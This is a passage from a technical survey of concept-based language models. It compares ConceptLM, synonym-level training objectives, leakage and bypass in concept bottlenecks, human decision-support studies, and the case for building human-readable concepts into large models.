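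Another comparison matters more for the question of placement. The gains shrank when the researchers stored one vector per fixed number of tokens instead of one per sentence, so sentence boundaries seem to help, at least in models this small.

### One code for every four tokens

*Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes ConceptLM, which divides text into fixed chunks of four tokens and averages the hidden states in each chunk. It splits the average into segments and matches each segment to the nearest of 64 learned codes. The list of codes for a chunk is its "concept". A small transformer predicts the next chunk's concept, and the model adds this prediction to its hidden states before choosing the tokens.

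In practice, the model takes a weighted blend of all 64 codes for each segment rather than choosing one, and the loss is the squared distance between this blend and the real average. The same kind of loss failed in Base-LCM. It probably does less harm here because the blend only guides the model, which still chooses every token separately.

Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2-based models on 8 billion tokens and compared them with three alternatives: plain GPT-2, GPT-2 with two extra layers to match the number of parameters, and ContextLM, which also processes groups of tokens but does not predict an explicit concept. The table gives perplexity on held-out web text.

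| Size of plain model | Plain | Extra layers | ContextLM | ConceptLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 22.04 | 21.22 | 20.68 | 20.56 |
| 355 million | 17.97 | 17.67 | 17.03 | 16.81 |
| 774 million | 16.01 | 15.89 | 15.41 | 15.20 |
| 1.5 billion | 14.99 | 14.94 | 14.60 | 14.40 |

ConceptLM is best at every size, and the extra layers explain little of its lead over plain GPT-2. But ContextLM achieves two-thirds to nine-tenths of the same improvement, so most of the benefit comes from processing text in groups. Predicting an explicit concept adds only 0.1 to 0.2. On a second design, Pythia, trained on 300 billion tokens, ContextLM was very slightly ahead on the training distribution at two of three sizes, though ConceptLM had the better average over four language tests.

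The researchers also added the method to an already trained Llama model with 8 billion parameters and trained it on another 9.6 billion tokens. The resulting model averaged 0.4 points higher on four benchmarks than the same model with ordinary further training.

### Keeping the token but changing the target

A less drastic option is to leave the model as it is and change what counts as a right answer. Ordinary training treats "blizzard" as a mistake when the text says "snow". In three 2026 papers, Shani and co-authors try to correct this by rewarding a set of words with a shared meaning.

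Iyer, Somani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, made the concept the unit of prediction for nouns. For each noun in about 8,000 training sentences, they collected either synonyms or more general terms, using the dictionary WordNet or a language model. Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani (2026), in *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens*, extended the idea to verbs and adjectives. They took the model's 100 most likely next tokens and kept up to ten that could replace the original word in that sentence. For "placed" in "this sticker can be placed here", the set might include "attached" and "put".

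The two papers use different losses:

averaged loss (Iyer and colleagues) = −average of log p(word) over the set

pooled loss (Zhang and colleagues) = −log of the sum of p(word) over the set

Suppose the set is "placed", "attached" and "put", and the text said "placed". With invented probabilities, the losses are as follows.

| Probabilities of the three words | Ordinary loss | Averaged loss | Pooled loss |
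|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.92 | 1.84 | 0.51 |
| 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 1.61 | 1.61 | 0.51 |

The ordinary loss is lower for the first row, and the averaged loss is lower for the second because it pushes the words towards equal probability. English speakers don't use synonyms equally often, so a model that learned to do so would write oddly. The pooled loss is the same for both rows because it depends only on the words' total probability, which seems closer to predicting a concept.

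Iyer and colleagues' evidence is weak. They report that concept training beat ordinary training on all seven of their benchmarks, but they compared the best of 32 concept-trained models with the best of 8 ordinary ones. On hate speech, the two tied at 90.5 per cent. Results also varied widely with the training data, and the same method scored 85 per cent on one benchmark after training on news but 33 per cent after training on YouTube comments. The words grouped into one concept also don't always share a meaning. The paper gives "pie" and "cookie" as synonyms of "cake", and its example of a model that has learned concepts spreads its prediction over "searches", "articles", "episodes" and "cases", which are different things.

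Zhang and colleagues ran better controls on nine base models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. One control replaced each synonym set with random words, and another trained on extra copies of the text with synonyms swapped in. The concept-trained models agreed best with human judgements of how similar two sentences are. Their agreement rose as the concept loss was given more weight, while more weight on random words made the random-word control worse. The concept-trained models also did better on science questions, but no better on tests of common sense.

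### How the target changes for one word

In *Conceptizer*, Zheng and Shani (2026) replaced these one-off sets with a permanent list of 9,061 concepts shared by all models. They collected synonyms for words in context from language models and WordNet, used another language model to remove those that didn't fit, and merged overlapping groups. Concept 1450, for example, contains "safety", "protection" and "security".

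In one training text, the words "practice the following sun" precede "safety". Ordinary training gives "safety" a target probability of 100 per cent. Conceptizer keeps the ordinary loss and adds a second one, whose target is spread over words that express the concept. The judging model had accepted "protection", "prevention" and "care" as replacements for "safety" in this text. Each word gets a weight based on how often the judging model accepted it in place of "safety" across up to 25 texts, and its share of the target is that weight divided by the sum of all the weights.

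| Word | Weight | Share of target | Part assigned to concept 1450 |
|---|---|---|---|
| safety | 1.00 | 37% | 37.0% |
| protection | 0.96 | 36% | 18.6% |
| prevention | 0.63 | 23% | 13.0% |
| care | 0.11 | 4% | 0% |
| Total | 2.70 | 100% | 68.7% |

The whole share for "safety" goes to concept 1450, the concept that contains both that word and most of the accepted synonyms. Half of the share for "protection" and half of the share for "prevention" also go to 1450, and the rest of each is split evenly among all the concepts the word belongs to, including 1450. "Care" isn't in 1450, so its share goes to other concepts.

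The next step is to convert the model's own prediction into concepts. Llama 1B initially gave "safety" and "protection" 32.1 per cent each. "Safety" belongs to 9 concepts and "protection" to 22, so concept 1450 receives a ninth of the probability of "safety" and a twenty-second of that of "protection". With small amounts from other words, its total is 5.2 per cent. The target is 68.7 per cent, about 13 times as much, so training raises the probability of the words in the concept, especially those that belong to few others. The model can't reach the target, because words divide their probability among concepts and the most it could give concept 1450 is 50 per cent.

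After 50,000 training steps, the probabilities at this position were as follows.

| Word | Ordinary further training | Conceptizer |
|---|---|---|
| safety | 34.0% | 25.5% |
| protection | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| care | 1.0% | 1.9% |

Here the actual next word lost probability to its synonyms, which isn't typical. Across 5,154 such positions in new text, Conceptizer raised the typical probability of the actual next word from 0.10 to 0.27 per cent, and that of its synonyms from 0.22 to 0.46 per cent. But perplexity over all tokens rose from 17.9 to 19.3, so the model became somewhat worse at predicting text in general.

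Conceptizer beat its baselines in 26 of 27 comparisons on science questions and 26 of 27 on classifying sentiment, emotion and toxicity, though it led ordinary further training by at most 1.9 points. Putting the extra weight on the real word alone, with no synonyms, did about as well on the same tasks. The gains may therefore come from stressing words such as nouns and verbs, not from grouping them by meaning. The better evidence for the concepts is that synonyms became more probable with them than without them.

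### Which units can a person name and change?

A Large Concept Model predicts a vector that decodes into a sentence, so a user can easily read the prediction, rewrite it, encode it again and let the model continue. Users can do the same with any token model by editing its text. The vector would offer something new if a person could use it to change one property of the sentence, such as how polite a character is, without changing the rest. None of its 1,024 numbers is labeled with a concept, so this would require a probe or a concept vector, just as it would for an ordinary hidden state. SONAR-LLM has the same limitation.

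| Predicted or stored unit | Can a person name it? | What can a person change? |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence vector (Large Concept Model, SONAR-LLM) | As a whole sentence, but not idea by idea | The sentence |
| Memory vector (Thought Gestalt) | Not directly, as it has no decoder | The whole vector, without knowing what it holds |
| Codes for four tokens (ConceptLM) | Only by studying the chunks that share a code | A code, with unknown effect |
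| Set of synonyms (the three changed targets) | Yes, it is a list of words | The list used in training, but no unit in the finished model |

ConceptLM's codes are the closest thing here to the features of a sparse autoencoder. A model with 12 segments has 768 codes, few enough to inspect one by one. But the codes can form about 5 × 10²¹ combinations, and a chunk can begin or end in the middle of a word, so there's little reason to expect most combinations to match an idea. In Shani's terms, ConceptLM operates above the token level but not over human concepts.

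By contrast, concept 1450, one of the synonym sets, has a meaning that people recognise, even if its members include "fortress" and "bunker", which don't fit after "sun". But Conceptizer uses the concept only to calculate a loss, so the finished model has the same layers and outputs as before, with no unit for 1450 that someone could switch off. A person could add up the probabilities of the concept's words to get the probability the model assigns to it, but they could do this for any language model using the same list. Shani acknowledges that changing the objective in this way leaves the architecture opaque.

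A small experiment by Barrault and colleagues comes closest to having both. At each paragraph break, their model first predicts a "plan", the SONAR vector of a short description of what comes next, and then writes the paragraph from it. This raised the coherence of its stories from 2.74 to 2.82 out of 5, a small but statistically significant gain. However, the Llama model that graded the stories had also written the descriptions used in training. A person can decode the plan and read its topic before the model writes the paragraph, and replacing it with a plan for another topic would be a simple test of whether the model follows it.

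## When a concept's value carries more than its name says

A person can name the units of a concept bottleneck and change them, but a name may describe only part of the information in a unit's value. Suppose a model scores news articles for "sports", and gives 0.71 to articles about men's teams and 0.74 to articles about women's teams. A reader would take both scores to mean "probably sports", but a later layer can also use the difference between them to predict the team's gender. If it subtracts 0.725 and multiplies the result by 100, it gets −1.5 or 1.5, which the logistic function converts into an 18 or 82 per cent probability that the team is a women's team. Researchers call this extra information in the score leakage. Madsen and colleagues use the same pairing of sports and gender to explain the problem, though the numbers here are only illustrative.

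Researchers disagree about how much the term covers. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) applies it to unnecessary information about other concepts. In the journal version of their paper, Debole and colleagues apply it only when the extra information systematically improves predictions across a dataset over those made from the true concept values. For a language model, the two definitions nearly coincide, because the model predicts the next token and almost any fact about a text makes some token more likely.

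### Why training encourages leakage

A score can encode a second fact with very little increase in concept loss. Suppose every article in the example is about sport, so the correct label is always 1, and half the articles are about women's teams. If every article scored 0.725, the average concept loss would be 0.3216. If one half scored 0.71 and the other 0.74, it would be 0.3218. When the task is to tell the two kinds of article apart, this difference in scores reduces the task loss from 0.69, the loss from guessing, to 0.20. Under joint training, λ would have to be above 2,000 for the increase in concept loss to outweigh that reduction.

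The trick works partly because the list has no unit for gender. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, list a bottleneck too small to hold the information in the input as one common explanation for leakage. Unnamed units can hold some of that information, but *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) shows that they don't fully solve the problem. Training the concept units without reference to the task doesn't fully solve it either. A soft score, which can take any value between 0 and 1, expresses confidence, and confidence can depend on other features of the input. If most of the training examples of "sports" were about men's teams, the score could differ for women's teams even if training didn't reward the difference.

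Hard scores, which can only be 0 or 1, would turn both 0.71 and 0.74 into 1. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that hard scores leak less, but still leak. For example, a unit could round doubtful cases up for one class and down for another. Sinha and Zhang report that hard scores leak more, but this is probably a mistake, since rounding a score can only remove information from it.

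In independent training, one of the methods Koh and colleagues tried, the final layer learns from the true concept labels. These are all zeros and ones, so the layer can't learn that 0.74 means something different from 0.71. Steerling-8B uses a partial version called teacher forcing, in which the labels randomly replace the predicted scores during training. When they do, the token loss can't push extra information into the scores. The labels replace the scores every time at first but less often later, so the model can still learn to leak information through the scores.

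Espinosa Zarlenga defends leakage in the position paper *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, and Debole and colleagues mention evidence that leakage can make a model more robust when people correct its concepts. That may justify some leakage in a classifier if accuracy matters most, but the name "sports" still wouldn't fully describe the score.

### An exact contribution with an incomplete name

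Madsen and colleagues distinguish causal from semantic faithfulness. An explanation is causally faithful if it correctly describes how the model calculates its output. The concept's variable must help produce the output, changing it must have the effect the explanation predicts, and the change must be of a kind the model was trained to handle. An explanation is semantically faithful if the concept's name accurately describes what the variable encodes and the concepts account for enough of the prediction.

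Suppose a "sports" score of 0.74 has a weight of 4 for the token "she", and so adds 2.96 to that token's logit. Because the output layer in Steerling-8B is linear, setting the score to 0 is guaranteed to lower the logit by exactly 2.96. This doesn't guarantee that "sports" fully describes what the score indicates. If the score also indicated that the text was about women, it would be misleading to say that the model favoured "she" because the text was about sport.

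Most measurements of leakage come from small image classifiers, but there are good reasons to expect it in language models too. Steerling-8B's labels apply to chunks of about 150 tokens of ordinary text, and training requires only that the concept appear somewhere in the chunk. If the model has to fill in 100 tokens and scores each one 0.03 for "sports", the chance that at least one is about sport is 95 per cent. A single token with a score of 0.95 and 99 with a score of 0 would satisfy the label equally well. The scores of individual tokens can therefore vary widely, and carry other information, while still satisfying the label.

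On the other hand, the linear output layer limits the effect of any one leaky score. If a concept at full strength adds 5 to a token's logit, a 0.03 increase in the concept's score raises the logit by 0.15 and the token's odds by 16 per cent. But Steerling-8B has 33,732 named concepts, and if 20 of them leaked the same fact to the same degree, the logit would rise by 3 and the odds twentyfold. None of the four interpretability measures in the scaling study tests for this directly. A direct test would check whether the scores for unrelated concepts predict a fact such as gender better than the concepts' labels do.

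### Labels from experts and from large models

Debole and colleagues ran a test of this kind on image classifiers. They ranked the concepts by how strongly their true labels correlated with the answer, weakest first. They then trained two linear classifiers on the first concept, on the first two, and so on. One classifier received the true labels and the other the model's predicted scores. The predicted scores shouldn't do better unless they carry something extra. For each number of concepts, the gap is the second classifier's F1 score minus the first's, with negative gaps counted as zero, and

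leakage = average gap / (1 − average F1 with true labels).

For example, suppose three concepts are added one at a time. If their true labels give F1 scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and their predicted scores give 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the average gap is 0.13 and leakage is 0.4. The measure may overstate leakage somewhat, because a soft score can also reflect how pronounced a feature is, which a yes-or-no label leaves out.

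The researchers used this test on three datasets to compare expert concept labels with labels from models that process both images and text. Shapes3D contains computer-generated objects, and the task is to detect a red pill. CelebA contains celebrity photographs, and the task is to predict gender from 39 other attributes. The third dataset covers the 200 bird species that Koh and colleagues used. Among the models, CLIP scores how well a description matches an image, Grounding DINO locates described objects, and LLaVA answers questions about images. Precision is the share of a model's labels that are correct, and recall is the share of true concepts that it labels.

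| Data | Source of labels | Label precision | Label recall | Task F1 | Concept AUC | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | Experts | – | – | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| | CLIP | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| | Grounding DINO | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| | LLaVA | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| CelebA | Experts | – | – | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| | CLIP | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
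| | Grounding DINO | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| | LLaVA | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| Birds | Experts | – | – | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| | CLIP | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Grounding DINO | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.02 |
| | LLaVA | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.02 |

With CLIP's labels, the Shapes3D classifier found the red pill almost as reliably as with expert labels, even though it detected the individual concepts badly. High task accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned its concepts. Many of the AUC values are below 0.5, which would ordinarily mean worse than guessing, so the comparison with the expert rows is more informative than the values themselves. Expert labels don't prevent leakage either, and the expert-labelled model leaked the most on the bird images.

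The quality of the machine-made labels varied widely, and Debole and colleagues suspect that the synthetic images in Shapes3D were too unlike the models' training data. This problem is less likely when a language model labels web pages, since they resemble the text it was trained on. But text labels have other faults, as CB-LLM's poor concept detection in Bhan and colleagues' tests suggests.

Madsen and colleagues checked Steerling-8B's labels with a language model that rated, from 1 to 5, how relevant each label was to its chunk. On text held out from training, the labelling model's choices averaged 2.94. The researchers set the threshold for success at 2, meaning the concept is at least minimally present, so a chunk labelled "sports" may mention sport only in passing. People rated similar samples of earlier labels about 0.4 higher than the rating model did, so the average may be slightly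 too low. This check can't detect labels that a chunk should have received but didn't.

They also tested whether the names made sense to people. Nine annotators saw lists of words typical of 100 concepts. They judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55 per cent of responses, and that they didn't in 17 per cent. In a second test, with 34 concepts, people rated how well different names fitted the words. The machine-written names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by other people 3.50, and names borrowed from similar concepts at most 2.72. This is good evidence that most names suit their word lists, but neither test checked whether the labels are on the right chunks or whether the finished model's scores measure the named concepts.

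Missing labels probably do more harm in a language model than in a classifier with a few dozen concepts. Nobody can check every chunk for tens of thousands of concepts, and Steerling-8B's concept loss treats an unlabelled concept as absent. Its training also optimises the unnamed units to reproduce whatever part of the hidden state the labelled concepts leave out. If a passage about prices lacks the label "price", training pushes the "price" unit towards zero and moves the information about price into the unnamed units.

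### When the names make no difference

In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) describe a failure they call the linearity problem. Many recent image classifiers compute concept scores with one linear layer and the answer with another. Two linear layers in a row are equivalent to one, so together they can reproduce an ordinary classifier that has no concepts.

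Suppose the hidden state has two numbers, *a* and *b*, and an ordinary classifier uses 3a + b. A concept model computes "wings" as a + b and "fur" as a − b. Its final layer can compute 2 × wings + fur, which is also 3a + b. The result would be the same whatever the two concepts were called. This works whenever there are at least as many independent concept scores as numbers in the hidden state.

To demonstrate the problem, Tapli and colleagues replaced relevant concepts with 2,500 random strings of letters and, separately, with words from a Wikipedia article on Roman law. Their linear models still classified more than 85 per cent of images correctly on ImageNet100, which has 100 classes. The researchers then put a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, between two layers of the part that computes the concept scores. Accuracy with random strings fell to roughly 60 per cent, about 25 points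 lower than with relevant concepts.

The paper concludes that the change makes predictions depend on the concepts. But guessing would give 1 per cent, so most of the accuracy remained when the concepts had meaningless names. The steps from the ReLU to the concept scores and from the scores to the answer are both still linear, so they can be combined into one. Accuracy probably dropped because the layers before these steps learned only to reproduce the concept scores, and scores for random strings preserve less of the information the classifier needs.

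Tapli and colleagues also propose testing the concept list before training. They take each image's 100 highest concept scores, convert them to probabilities and calculate the entropy, which is low when a few concepts stand out and reaches 4.61 when all 100 score the same. On ImageNet100, the entropy averaged 3.66 for relevant concepts, 4.50 for concepts from Roman law and 4.57 for random strings. The gap was much smaller for birds, at 4.31 for human-made attributes and 4.49 for Roman law, so the test may miss subtler faults in a list.

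Steerling-8B avoids the exact linearity problem because it passes each named concept's score through a logistic function. But its residual term causes a similar problem, because the output layer still receives the original hidden state. Replacing all the concept vectors in the finished model with random ones would leave its predictions unchanged, so good benchmark results can't show that its concepts are meaningful. Removing the residual term would make a comparison with random vectors informative.

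The problem applies directly to a purely linear design such as *Concept Layers*. Its Yelp model had fewer concepts than dimensions, so it couldn't reproduce every possible classifier, but a language model with thousands of linear concept scores could. Steerling-8B has more than eight named concepts for each of its 4,096 dimensions, so adding more concepts would not by itself make a linear bottleneck stricter.

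### Predictions that bypass the concepts

Accurate scores with accurate names explain little if the model bases its predictions on something else. Tapli and colleagues criticise image classifiers with extra unnamed units for this reason. Instead of adding such units, they train the final layer to imitate an ordinary classifier's predictions. This raised accuracy on ImageNet100 from 82.3 to 85.5 per cent, compared with 91.3 for the ordinary classifier. They acknowledge that imitation might encourage leakage, which would move the unexplained information into the named units.

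Bypass is a bigger danger for language models than for the image classifiers because language models rely much more on the unnamed route. In the language model CB-LLM, the named units controlled the text far less reliably without adversarial training, which removes information about the named concepts from the unnamed channel. Madsen and colleagues warn of a related failure, in which the residual term accounts for most of each logit, so the concepts would explain almost nothing even though the breakdown would still be exact. Their measure of concept contribution can detect this failure, but it can't detect when a prediction relies mainly on unnamed concepts.

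Researchers can test whether information about a concept bypasses the unit named for it in at least two ways. They can train a classifier to predict the concept from the unnamed parts alone. If the classifier succeeds, those parts contain the information, although the model may not use it there. Researchers can also change only the named unit's score and check whether the text changes as the name suggests. A weak effect would mean either that the concept doesn't matter much for that text or that the information reaches the output by another path, so the two tests work best together.

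Steering Steerling-8B as its makers describe is not a clean version of the second test. To strengthen a concept, they add its vector to the hidden state at every layer from a chosen point onwards, which therefore changes the named, unnamed and residual parts together. To suppress a concept, they subtract its vector in the same way and also lower the logits of the tokens it promotes. When they didn't limit the logit change to those tokens, suppressing a publishing concept made unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" more likely. These methods may control the text well, but their success wouldn't show that the named score was responsible for the original prediction.

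### Do concepts help people make decisions?

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) tested the practical value of concepts with 705 people. In one study, participants judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, they decided which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. Each person judged ten items with no help, with the model's answer, with the answer and six concepts, or with the answer and six concepts that they could switch on and off. The researchers chose the items so that the model was right on eight of the ten.

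| Help | Emails judged correctly | Birds judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and adjustable concepts | 83% | 83% |

For emails, people did better with any kind of help than with none, but seeing concepts was not significantly better overall than seeing only the model's answer. When the model was wrong, however, people who saw fixed concepts judged 68 per cent of emails correctly, compared with 55 per cent for those who saw only the answer. For birds, both groups with concepts did significantly better than people without help, while the answer-only group did not. The differences between the concept groups and the answer-only group were again not significant.

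Adjusting the concepts seemed to help only with birds. Participants were right on 88 per cent of the photographs where they changed a concept and 79 per cent of those where they didn't. For emails, the figures were 82 and 83 per cent. About a third of the people who could adjust concepts never did. Excluding them raised the bird group's accuracy to 86 per cent, significantly above the answer-only group, but the people who did adjust concepts may have been more motivated. Bogani and colleagues think motivation is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the same exclusion made no difference for emails.

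The concepts were also clearer in the bird task than in the email task. The bird concepts were visible features such as a striped chest, while the email concepts included time pressure and an "operational tone". When two of the researchers labelled the items independently, they agreed on 90 per cent of the bird concepts but only 74 per cent of the email concepts. Language models had also produced the email dataset's concept labels. In an exploratory analysis of the bird study, people who couldn't adjust the concepts were less likely to accept a correct answer when more of the concepts were wrong. Each additional error multiplied their odds of accepting it by about 0.72. Errors had almost no effect on people who could adjust the concepts.

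The email study is probably the better guide to language models, because many concepts in text are matters of judgement. But both studies used six concepts and a choice between two answers. A language model with a concept layer can have thousands of concept scores at every token, so software would have to choose which ones to show. Ranking them by their contribution to the logits would be a natural method, but it would favour concepts with large effects whether or not their names were accurate. People judging open-ended text might also have no correct answer in mind, which would make a wrong concept harder to notice. Researchers could test this by asking people to find and correct errors in a model's writing, with and without being shown its concepts, some of them deliberately misnamed.

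## Whether large models should be made to reason through concepts

Seeing a classifier's concepts has helped people only modestly so far, so the case for building concepts into large models rests mainly on the quality of the explanations. Madsen and colleagues make that case from three premises:

1. An explanation that researchers extract after training has no guarantee of matching how the model computed its output.
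2. A concept layer that is part of the model from the start does have that guarantee.
3. The layer makes the model only slightly worse.

Shani draws on cognitive science to reach a similar conclusion, arguing that nothing in ordinary training makes a model's features as stable or as easy to combine as human concepts. She wants developers to choose deliberately where concepts enter a model and whether they come from the model itself or from human sources such as knowledge graphs, but she doesn't recommend a particular architecture. Changing the training objective is comparatively easy but leaves the architecture opaque. People can find and edit concepts directly if the architecture itself is changed, although this requires a more invasive redesign.

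### Testing the three premises

The first premise is correct if it means only that post-hoc explanations are not guaranteed to be right. Ordinary training rewards only good predictions, so it doesn't ensure that a probe or a sparse autoencoder will find the variables the model uses. But post-hoc explanations can still be right, and they can pass intervention tests, such as the swap of "spider" for "ant" in Claude. Researchers do have to test each concept separately.

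Madsen and colleagues add that two models with the same accuracy can work differently inside, so an explanation of one training run may contradict an explanation of the next. They propose fixing the list of concepts, and how the concepts' contributions add up, before training. Two runs would then use the same terms, but they might still attribute the same word to different concepts. Training the same concept model twice and comparing the contributions would show whether they do. Shani points out that researchers have mostly run such stability tests on post-hoc methods and have not yet extended them to bottlenecks.

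The second premise depends on what the guarantee covers. Guide Labs requires that an explanation predict the effect of an intervention to within a tolerance ξ:

|actual change in logit − predicted change in logit| ≤ ξ

If concept contributions simply add up before a linear output layer, ξ is zero. However, this exactness comes from the arithmetic, and an ordinary model can have it too. Suppose a researcher takes the final hidden state *h*, after the model's last rescaling step, and splits it into the vectors of a sparse autoencoder's active features plus whatever error *e* remains:

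h = f₁ + f₂ + … + e

logit = u · f₁ + u · f₂ + … + u · e,

where *u* is the token's vocabulary vector. Removing f₁ lowers the logit by exactly u · f₁, with no special training. What Guide Labs' approach adds is a set of names that exist before the model does, and training that pushes information into the units with those names. These are real advantages, but they concern whether the names fit, which leakage can undermine however exact the sums are.

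On the third premise, the loss in performance looks tolerable for the version Guide Labs built, which lets information bypass the concepts. A smaller test model without that bypass performed clearly worse. But a model without the bypass would give the strongest explanation, and the argument needs that explanation and a small loss in performance in the same model.

### Reasoning that happens before the last layer

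A concept layer just before the output does not show the reasoning in earlier layers. In the question about the animal that spins webs, the concepts behind the answer "8" might include "animals" and "numbers" without showing that the model had first identified a spider.

One reply is that concept training may also organise the earlier layers, since Madsen and colleagues argue that constraints work best while a model is still forming its representations. This is plausible, and researchers could test it by comparing the middle layers of a concept model with those of an otherwise identical model without the concept layer. Another response is to move the bottleneck to the middle of the network, as in *Concept Layers*. The later layers would then have to work from the concepts, but each concept's effect on a logit would no longer be a simple product.

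A measure from Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, gives a sense of how much the position matters. Opaque serial depth is the longest chain of basic operations that a model can perform between one readable step and the next. Each operation combines at most two numbers. Adding four numbers therefore takes two steps, because two pairs can be added at the same time. For Gemma 3 27B, with the tokens as the readable steps, the researchers calculate an upper bound of

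11,322 + 20 × log₂(number of tokens),

or 11,662 at the longest text the model accepts.

Suppose the same model had a strict layer of human-readable concepts just before its output. Computing a logit from the concepts means multiplying pairs of numbers and adding a few thousand products, which takes about 14 sequential steps. More than 11,000 steps would still come before the concepts. Putting the strict layer halfway up the model instead would cut the longest sequence of unreadable steps roughly in half. With a residual term, neither placement would shorten that sequence, because the longest path could bypass the concepts.

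### Missing words and lost distinctions

A list of named concepts also assumes that people have names for what a model represents. In a 2025 position paper that Shani cites, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that we can't understand AI with our existing vocabulary, and they propose coining new words. If they are right, a model restricted to familiar concepts would either lose some of what it could otherwise represent or express it through concepts whose names don't fit.

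Ordinary words can also be combined to describe some things that have no one-word name. Natural language autoencoders used short passages of text to recover most, but not all, of the variance in hidden states. Steerling-8B's unnamed concepts preserve information that has no name, but relying on them concedes the objection, because the resulting predictions can't readily be explained in words.

Shani also worries that, under her own proposal, a model may merge things it would otherwise have learned to tell apart if designers fix the concepts too early. A single concept for "complaint about service", for example, can't distinguish a rude waiter from a slow one.

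Guide Labs' labelling process shows that even a long list of concepts requires a lot of merging. A language model gave short tags to 44 million chunks of text, producing 14 million different tags, of which about a million appeared more than 15 times. Guide Labs clustered and filtered these into 33,732 concepts, about one for every 30 common tags. Much of this reduction is harmless because many tags were near-duplicates, but Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that concepts are necessarily coarser than tags. The resulting vocabulary is also less clearly human, since a language model proposed the tags and people judged only samples of the results.

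There is little direct evidence on how much such merging harms a model. Concept training neither helped nor harmed Zhang and colleagues' models on common-sense tests. The researchers think these tests depend on expectations about physical situations that groups of synonyms don't capture. A multiple-choice test could easily miss a loss of nuance, though. Perplexity is more sensitive, and it rose under Conceptizer. Steerling-8B can keep finer distinctions outside its list of concepts, which a model with a strict bottleneck can't do.

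### If ordinary networks are already readable

Imposing concepts would be less useful if researchers could interpret the parts of an ordinary model. Cammarata thinks they mostly can, since he estimates that most neurons in current language models have one main function.

His work on an image classifier called InceptionV1 suggests a third option besides finding concepts and imposing them. Developers might be able to choose architectures for readability and let the model form its own concepts. He could interpret almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. After he added architectural improvements that other researchers had developed to help deep networks learn, he found 99 to 100 per cent of them easy to interpret, with the same training data and model size. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader categories, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car. This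 approach would avoid the problem of a fixed list, but the evidence comes from one family of image models and largely from one researcher's judgement of what is readable.

Readable neurons also don't necessarily have short names. Cammarata describes one that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". That history makes sense once traced, but a label such as "DIY" would leave out part of what the neuron does. A full account of one token may also involve hundreds of thousands of neurons. A concept list is easier to search, provided its names are accurate.

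### Predicting through concepts and reasoning with them

A model predicts through concepts if its scores for "rude waiter" and "slow kitchen" help determine its next word. Reasoning with concepts would mean deriving a further concept from them by a rule that people can read, such as "if the waiter is rude and the kitchen is slow, the service is bad". CB-LLM and Steerling-8B only predict through concepts, since they compute every concept score directly from the hidden state. An ordinary model can get from "spider" to "8" when asked about legs, but its rule is spread over learned weights.

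In *CLMN*, Yang (2025) added readable rules to a classifier of restaurant reviews. The rules use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" subtracts a value from 1. If "rude waiter" is 0.9 and "slow kitchen" is 0.5, the statement that both are true scores 0.5. However, the rules lead from concepts to the final label with no intermediate concepts. A separate layer, rather than the rules, makes the decision using the concepts and the original features of the text, because Yang expected the rules to perform badly alone.

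In a system by Yu and Zhao (2026), in *Distilling LLM Reasoning into a Graph of Concept Predictors*, concepts do depend on one another. A large language model lists the yes-or-no concepts a person would check and notes which earlier ones each depends on. For a restaurant review, judgements of the food and the service lead to an overall impression, which leads to the verdict. A small network then computes each concept:

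concept = f(vector for the text, values of the concepts it depends on)

A correction to the judgement of the service therefore passes on to the overall impression. The system beat an ordinary concept bottleneck on all eight benchmarks. But *f* is a learned network, so nobody can read the rule it follows, and it can bypass the earlier concepts because it also receives the whole text. The system is also a small classifier that can't write text.

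The nearest attempt in a model that does write text comes from Helff, Härle and colleagues (2025), in *ActivationReasoning*. They attached a sparse autoencoder to one layer of Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-2-9B, without changing the model, and used it in three steps:

1. **Detect.** Each concept corresponds to one or more of the autoencoder's features, and the system treats it as true when their combined activation passes a threshold.
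2. **Infer.** A logic program applies rules that the user has supplied until they yield no new conclusions. For example, "bridge", "San Francisco" and "USA" together imply "Golden Gate Bridge".
3. **Steer.** The system adds the vectors for the relevant concepts to the model's hidden state, which pushes the model to write an answer that agrees with the conclusion.

The table gives accuracy on logic puzzles that require one, three or five steps. Each puzzle consists of some rules and a conclusion, and the task is to determine whether the conclusion follows from the rules.

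| Model | One step | Three steps | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.0% | 50.8% | 50.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with ActivationReasoning | 95.0% | 95.6% | 95.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 96.2% | 66.7% | 62.1% |
| GPT-4o | 97.3% | 74.4% | 66.4% |

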